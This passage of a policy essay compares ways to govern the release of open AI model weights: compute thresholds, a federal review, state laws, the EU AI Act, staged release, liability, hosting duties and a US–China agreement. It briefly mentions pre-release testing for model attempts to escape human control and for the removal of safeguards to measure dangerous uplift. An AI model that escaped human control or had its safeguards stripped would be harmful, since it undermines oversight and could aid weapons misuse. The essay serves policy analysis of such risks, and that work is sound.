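Late review, however, protects against public misuse better for weights than it did for the flu papers. A scientist who hears the main result at a conference has learned something useful, whereas someone who hears about an unreleased model can't run it. A reviewer can therefore keep the whole model from the public until the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. The harder problem is that the developer has already spent money on the model, which gives it a strong reason to fight a refusal.

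### What could replace the grant

The NIH can refuse to pay for an experiment, but leading AI developers pay for their own training. A government that wants to intervene early therefore needs control over something else those developers depend on.

Computing power is the most obvious candidate, because a developer must arrange it before training starts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only to decide which closed weights needed an export licence. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, Chatham House went further and proposed limiting the computing power available for training.

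A computing threshold, like the list of 15 agents, is clear about what it covers but misses anything just outside. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold however dangerous it was, just as the 2012 list omitted SARS and MERS. Replacing the threshold with a general definition of danger would bring back the vagueness that Lipsitch complains about. A better rule would use computing power to decide which developers must submit a training plan, and tests of the model to decide what they may do with the model.

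Government contracts are closer to grants, because the federal government already attaches conditions to what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of accuracy and political neutrality. If the government adopted Hedlin's proposal to subsidise American open models, it could also require developers to submit their plans before training. But a company with enough private customers can turn the money down more easily than most university laboratories can, and Chinese developers are unlikely to be eligible for it.

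Grant conditions could still help control training data. Federally funded laboratories produce some of the pathogen data that could make a biological model dangerous, and the 2026 policy lets reviewers require limits on sharing information from risky projects. A funding agency could require a laboratory to put its most sensitive results in a controlled archive, like the one IBBIS runs, instead of on a public website. Developers could filter the data that is already public, as O'Brien and colleagues did. These measures wouldn't restrict data that people have already copied, and they would do little about cyberattacks.

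The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if someone uses it to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects.

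### Testing whether earlier control works

Officials could test early review on old grant proposals. They might collect 1,000, including 10 that led to results a later panel wanted to restrict. New reviewers would read the proposals without knowing the results. If they flagged eight of the 10 and only 30 others, early review would look worthwhile. If they flagged three of the 10 and 200 others, it would miss most of the dangerous projects and delay much harmless work. Officials would have to leave out famous cases such as Fouchier's, because any virologist would recognise them.

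They should also track what happens to the rejected projects. If most of the scientists found private or foreign money and did the same experiments, the funding rule would mainly have moved the risk to places with less oversight.

For AI, reviewers could read developers' training plans and predict, before training begins, how each model would score on tests of biological and cyber skills. They would then compare their predictions with the results for models of different sizes from several developers. If the predictions were accurate, a government could reasonably require changes to a plan before training. If they were little better than guesses, it would do better to focus on securing and testing finished models.

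## Which mechanisms could govern the release of weights

If officials can't judge a model from its training plan, they have to evaluate it after training. As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. Federal review is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models. California and the European Union require some developers to assess or disclose the risks of what they publish, and Congress is considering bills that would let officials block a release.

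### The federal review

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design the review. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in industry wanted 14.

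The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing a model. It mentions neither open weights nor biology. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the review, even if its developer wanted to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to participate and that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

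Officials showed the finished framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks the exemption resulted partly from lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association.

The exemption may not last. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that administration advisers told the companies only that they would not test open models for the time being. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities leaped ahead. Outsiders can't tell how big a leap would trigger a review, because the framework is secret.

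The secrecy of the AI review framework favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the details outsiders could not establish.

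Conner also calls the system "de facto" licensing, and Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, shares MacCarthy's doubt that companies can really refuse, according to Gao. Officially, the administration still prefers cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the administration announced a second executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

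Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### State laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the publication of weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions by the time of release. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

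Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. California protects employees who report dangers, but it does not approve or refuse releases.

Incident reporting works less well for open weights because their developers may never learn of an incident. Under SB 53, even the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

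New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own safety framework, though possibly months after the company published the weights.

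The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if it publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data.

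The lighter terms no longer apply once a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

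These are the strongest rules now in force for open weights, and they apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. But a recall order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing safeguards takes far less. Özcan and colleagues also worry that weak enforcement could leave closed models facing rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little.

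### What a workable mechanism needs

The cryptography and H5N1 disputes, together with the court cases and export orders that followed, suggest six tests for any new mechanism:

- **A competent reviewer.** The NSA could judge cryptography papers because its staff did similar work.
- **Few enough cases.** The NSA handled about 46 papers in its first years of review, whereas Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models.
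- **A deadline.** Maryland's film censors had none, which was one reason they lost in the Supreme Court.
- **A route of appeal.** The June order against Anthropic ended before any judge had ruled on it.
- **Reach over foreign suppliers.** Export controls on encryption lost much of their value as foreign products multiplied.
- **Something left to control after a leak.** Xerox had no way to get Merkle's paper back once Gilmore had posted it.

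### Testing with a power to refuse

Under the simplest mechanism, a developer submits its model before publishing the weights, and reviewers remove the safeguards and test what the model can do. They approve the release if the model stays below a set level of danger. Otherwise the developer must keep the weights private, change the model or appeal.

Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Gao. MacCarthy wants the same for open models in particular. Three bills before Congress, all described by Hashim and colleagues, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

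- The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model and rely on independent organisations to verify its safety.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff use them, as well as before release.

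All three would leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. OpenAI wants a single national standard. Google would prefer to have voluntary audits checked by an independent body that industry backs and the government supervises. Google's plan might attract better testers than a government agency could hire, but a body that depends on developers for support may hesitate to refuse their models.

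Testers can miss an ability that users discover only after the weights are public. The best response is to set the limit for release below the score considered dangerous. If better prompting and extra training usually raise a model's score by 10 points in the year after release, and 60 points is dangerous, reviewers should refuse any model that scores above 50. The drawback is that they will refuse some models that would have been harmless.

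Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods. They cite the British institute's "safety cases", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. A safety case also helps an appeal judge, who can see which claim the reviewers rejected.

The SAFE AI Act's main problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by less than a year, people will be able to download models as good as today's best hosted ones before those measures begin.

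### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. The American company Thinking Machines sets out such a plan in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The main stages are:

1. A limited group, including people who defend computer systems, uses the hosted model.
2. The public uses it while the company monitors for misuse.
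3. Customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company can still cut them off.
4. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

Vetted safety researchers can also examine the model's internal workings at some point before the last stage. The company doesn't publish the model automatically. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe later, after people have improved their defences.

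Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour, including image and audio tests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested the model for risks such as help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts to escape human control. The company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found they did no better on weapons and cyber tasks than other open models. The decision to publish was fairly easy, however, because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company concedes it has not settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt its progress.

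In 2024, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* considered requiring staged release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some future weights going only to verified users.

Staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems, and researchers with permission to fine-tune the model can find out how dangerous it becomes without its safeguards. Monitored use reveals little about what criminals would do with the weights, however, because a patient criminal will wait for the download. Staged release is weakest when it is voluntary, since a company that takes six months over it may lose customers to one that publishes its weights on the first day. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the plan, because its hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, would benefit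 from the third stage.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

A government could regulate the companies that distribute and run models. It would publish a list of models that had failed testing, along with digital fingerprints of their files. Sites such as Hugging Face would have to remove those files and block new uploads of them. Cloud companies would have to check who was renting large amounts of computing power and refuse to run the listed models. Uploaders could appeal if a site removed the wrong model.

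MacCarthy argues that this would reach most users. He also sees a diplomatic reason to include foreign models, since Washington would have more to bargain with if every developer had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market. He thinks exempting open models gives that advantage away.

Even slight fine-tuning changes a file's fingerprint, so a banned model could soon reappear under another name. Sites could look for similar weights instead of identical files, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights nearly the same. Small models are harder to control. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, so its owner can run it on a single powerful machine without a cloud company knowing.

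These duties would also require some intrusion, because a cloud company can't tell whether a hospital is running a banned model without inspecting the hospital's files or activity. Hospitals often choose open models to keep their data private. Limiting inspections to customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models would spare most hospitals but miss small dangerous models.

### Liability and the safe-harbour trade

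A legislature could let developers publish weights but make them pay for any resulting harm. The SAFE AI Act would make a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against other people. This rule suits an accident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it suits deliberate misuse less well because the model is then doing what its user wants, and the user may have modified it first.

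Liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has the same financial reason to avoid a $10 billion disaster as a $1 trillion one. Requiring insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see test results before covering a release, although no insurer could cover a pandemic in full.

Some proposals include a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow certain rules from legal liability. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes one for antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. This safe harbour would not excuse a developer from paying for harm its model caused.

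AI companies have asked Congress for permission to cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Gupta and his co-authors would grant it on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases instead of relying on Chinese models.

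The trade is attractive because it gives companies a reason to accept outside evaluation, but its value depends on whether antitrust law is stopping them from cooperating. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation on safety. But Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already agreed to work together on judging the severity of safeguard bypasses, so the barrier can't be absolute. If companies can get most of what they want without the safe harbour, few will give up their weights for it. A fair reply is that the companies would not be asking for protection they didn't need.

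A release schedule also puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model, since failing it would disappoint the developer's customers as well as the developer. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a company meet its deadline with an older or weaker model.

### Monitoring with a trigger

In 2024 NTIA recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being. Meanwhile, officials would collect evidence about open and closed models, evaluate it against set indicators of risk, and restrict certain models if the evidence crossed a threshold. The plan is now mainly of historical interest, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order under which NTIA had written the report.

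NTIA thought monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it aim any restrictions at particular dangers. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive, especially for small companies, and might force developers to reveal trade secrets. It also warned against careless thresholds. Its definition of a powerful model started at 10 billion parameters, but people were already using smaller models to make sexual images of children.

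If officials wait for evidence before limiting releases, the model that triggers the limit may already be public. They can partly avoid this by watching hosted models. AISI estimates that open models trail hosted ones by four to seven months on cyber skills, so if a hosted model crosses the threshold in January, officials have until about May to limit open ones. The gap may be different for biology, and four months is enough only if Congress has already given officials the power to act.

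AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that the risks are better understood behind the frontier. That is a good argument for a trigger, since developers could freely publish models similar to those already studied. The reported American framework could work this way, but developers can't prepare for a secret trigger.

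### An agreement between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments could agree to stop their own developers from publishing models that fail a shared test. They would need to choose a few dangers, agree on thresholds, test their own companies' models and warn each other when one failed. MacCarthy thinks this is feasible for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, provided the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". He notes that the two governments already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scams. They were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026.

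A breach of such an agreement would be easy to detect, because publishing weights is a public act. Arms control agreements are often harder to check, since a country can hide a laboratory or a missile. The two governments could also keep using the restricted models themselves, so neither would have to give up a military advantage.

China has less obvious reasons to accept, because open releases have won its companies users and influence abroad. The best reply is that the agreement would cover only the few models that failed the tests, and that an engineered pandemic would reach China too. A harder problem is that a detailed biological test can reveal what a weapons maker needs to know. The governments might have to share scores and general descriptions but keep the questions secret, which would require each to trust the other's testers. They would also need to bring in France and any other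 country whose companies could publish an equivalent model.

### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Competent reviewer | Few enough cases | Deadline | Appeal | Foreign reach | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a power to refuse | Yes, if the agency can hire testers | Yes, for the largest models | The law can set one | To a court | Only through access to the market | Nothing |
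| Staged release | The developer, unless outsiders check | Yes | The developer decides | Unnecessary if voluntary | None | Nothing |
| Hosting and cloud duties | Depends on someone else's test | Few models, but many altered copies | Removal can take hours | Possible for uploaders | Over foreign models on American services | Some control over copies and computers |
| Liability | A court, after the harm | Yes | Cases may take years | Yes | Weak if the company has no local assets | A claim for damages |
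| Antitrust safe harbour | An independent evaluator | Yes | The release schedule | Congress would have to add one | None | Nothing |
| Monitoring with a trigger | Government testers | Yes, if officials watch only leading models | Only if the law sets one | Possible once limits apply | Can detect foreign models but not stop them | A warning to defenders |
| US–China agreement | Both governments' testers | Yes | The two sides would have to agree one | Unlikely | The best available | Help in removing copies |

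Testing with a power to refuse release does best on the first four criteria, and courts already know how to supervise such a scheme. It does little about foreign developers or leaks. Duties on hosting and cloud companies partly address both problems, but they need a reliable test to decide which models to ban, so the two mechanisms should be used together. An agreement with China would add the most, but it is the least certain to happen.

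### One model that fails its test

Suppose an American company has built a model with 400 billion parameters. Testers remove its safeguards and give supervised novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Of the 100 novices who use internet search, 12 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 who use the model. The limit is 10 extra successes, so the model fails the test with 18.

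If an American developer were willing to release this model's weights, the federal review would not apply, because it concerns cyber skills and reportedly exempts open weights. California would require a large developer to summarise its findings but would let it release the weights. The European Commission could intervene if the developer offered the model in Europe.

Officials with the power to refuse a release would tell the developer to keep the weights private. The developer could then train a new version without the most dangerous biology texts and try again. If 15 of 100 novices succeeded with the new version, it would add only three successes and pass. Under staged release, the developer could meanwhile give vetted vaccine researchers hosted access to the original model.

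The other mechanisms would mostly support that decision. Liability would give the company's lawyers another reason to wait, and hosting sites would have nothing to remove. Under the Manhattan Institute's trade, the model would not qualify for publication, though the company might have to release a safer one. Officials monitoring the field would learn that open models might soon become equally dangerous. The officials would also warn Beijing to look for similar results if there were an agreement with China.

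**A developer abroad.** If a Chinese company built an equivalent model and planned to publish it, an American refusal could keep the model off the American market but couldn't stop the release. The company would have no duty to publish in stages, would gain nothing from an American antitrust exemption, and might have no American assets for a court to seize. The European Commission could fine the company if it did business in Europe, but might have difficulty collecting.

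American sites could remove the model's weights within hours, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model. Most businesses would then avoid it, but a foreign data centre could still offer it to anyone. American officials would learn what the model could do through monitoring, probably after its release. Of these mechanisms, only an agreement with Beijing could prevent publication.

**A leaked file.** Suppose the American developer keeps its weights private, but an employee posts them online. Testing, staged release and the antitrust trade no longer help with that model. The file is 200 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Running the model takes several specialised chips, which most people would have to rent.

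Hosting sites could take down the copies they found, and cloud companies could watch for customers running the model. China could do the same under an agreement. The threat of liability might have made the developer protect its weights better, but a lawsuit now would bring only compensation.

Monitoring would become more useful at this point because the earlier test had shown which laboratory skills the model improved. Officials could warn DNA synthesis companies to look more closely at orders related to those skills. The companies can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the customer used a model, or which one.
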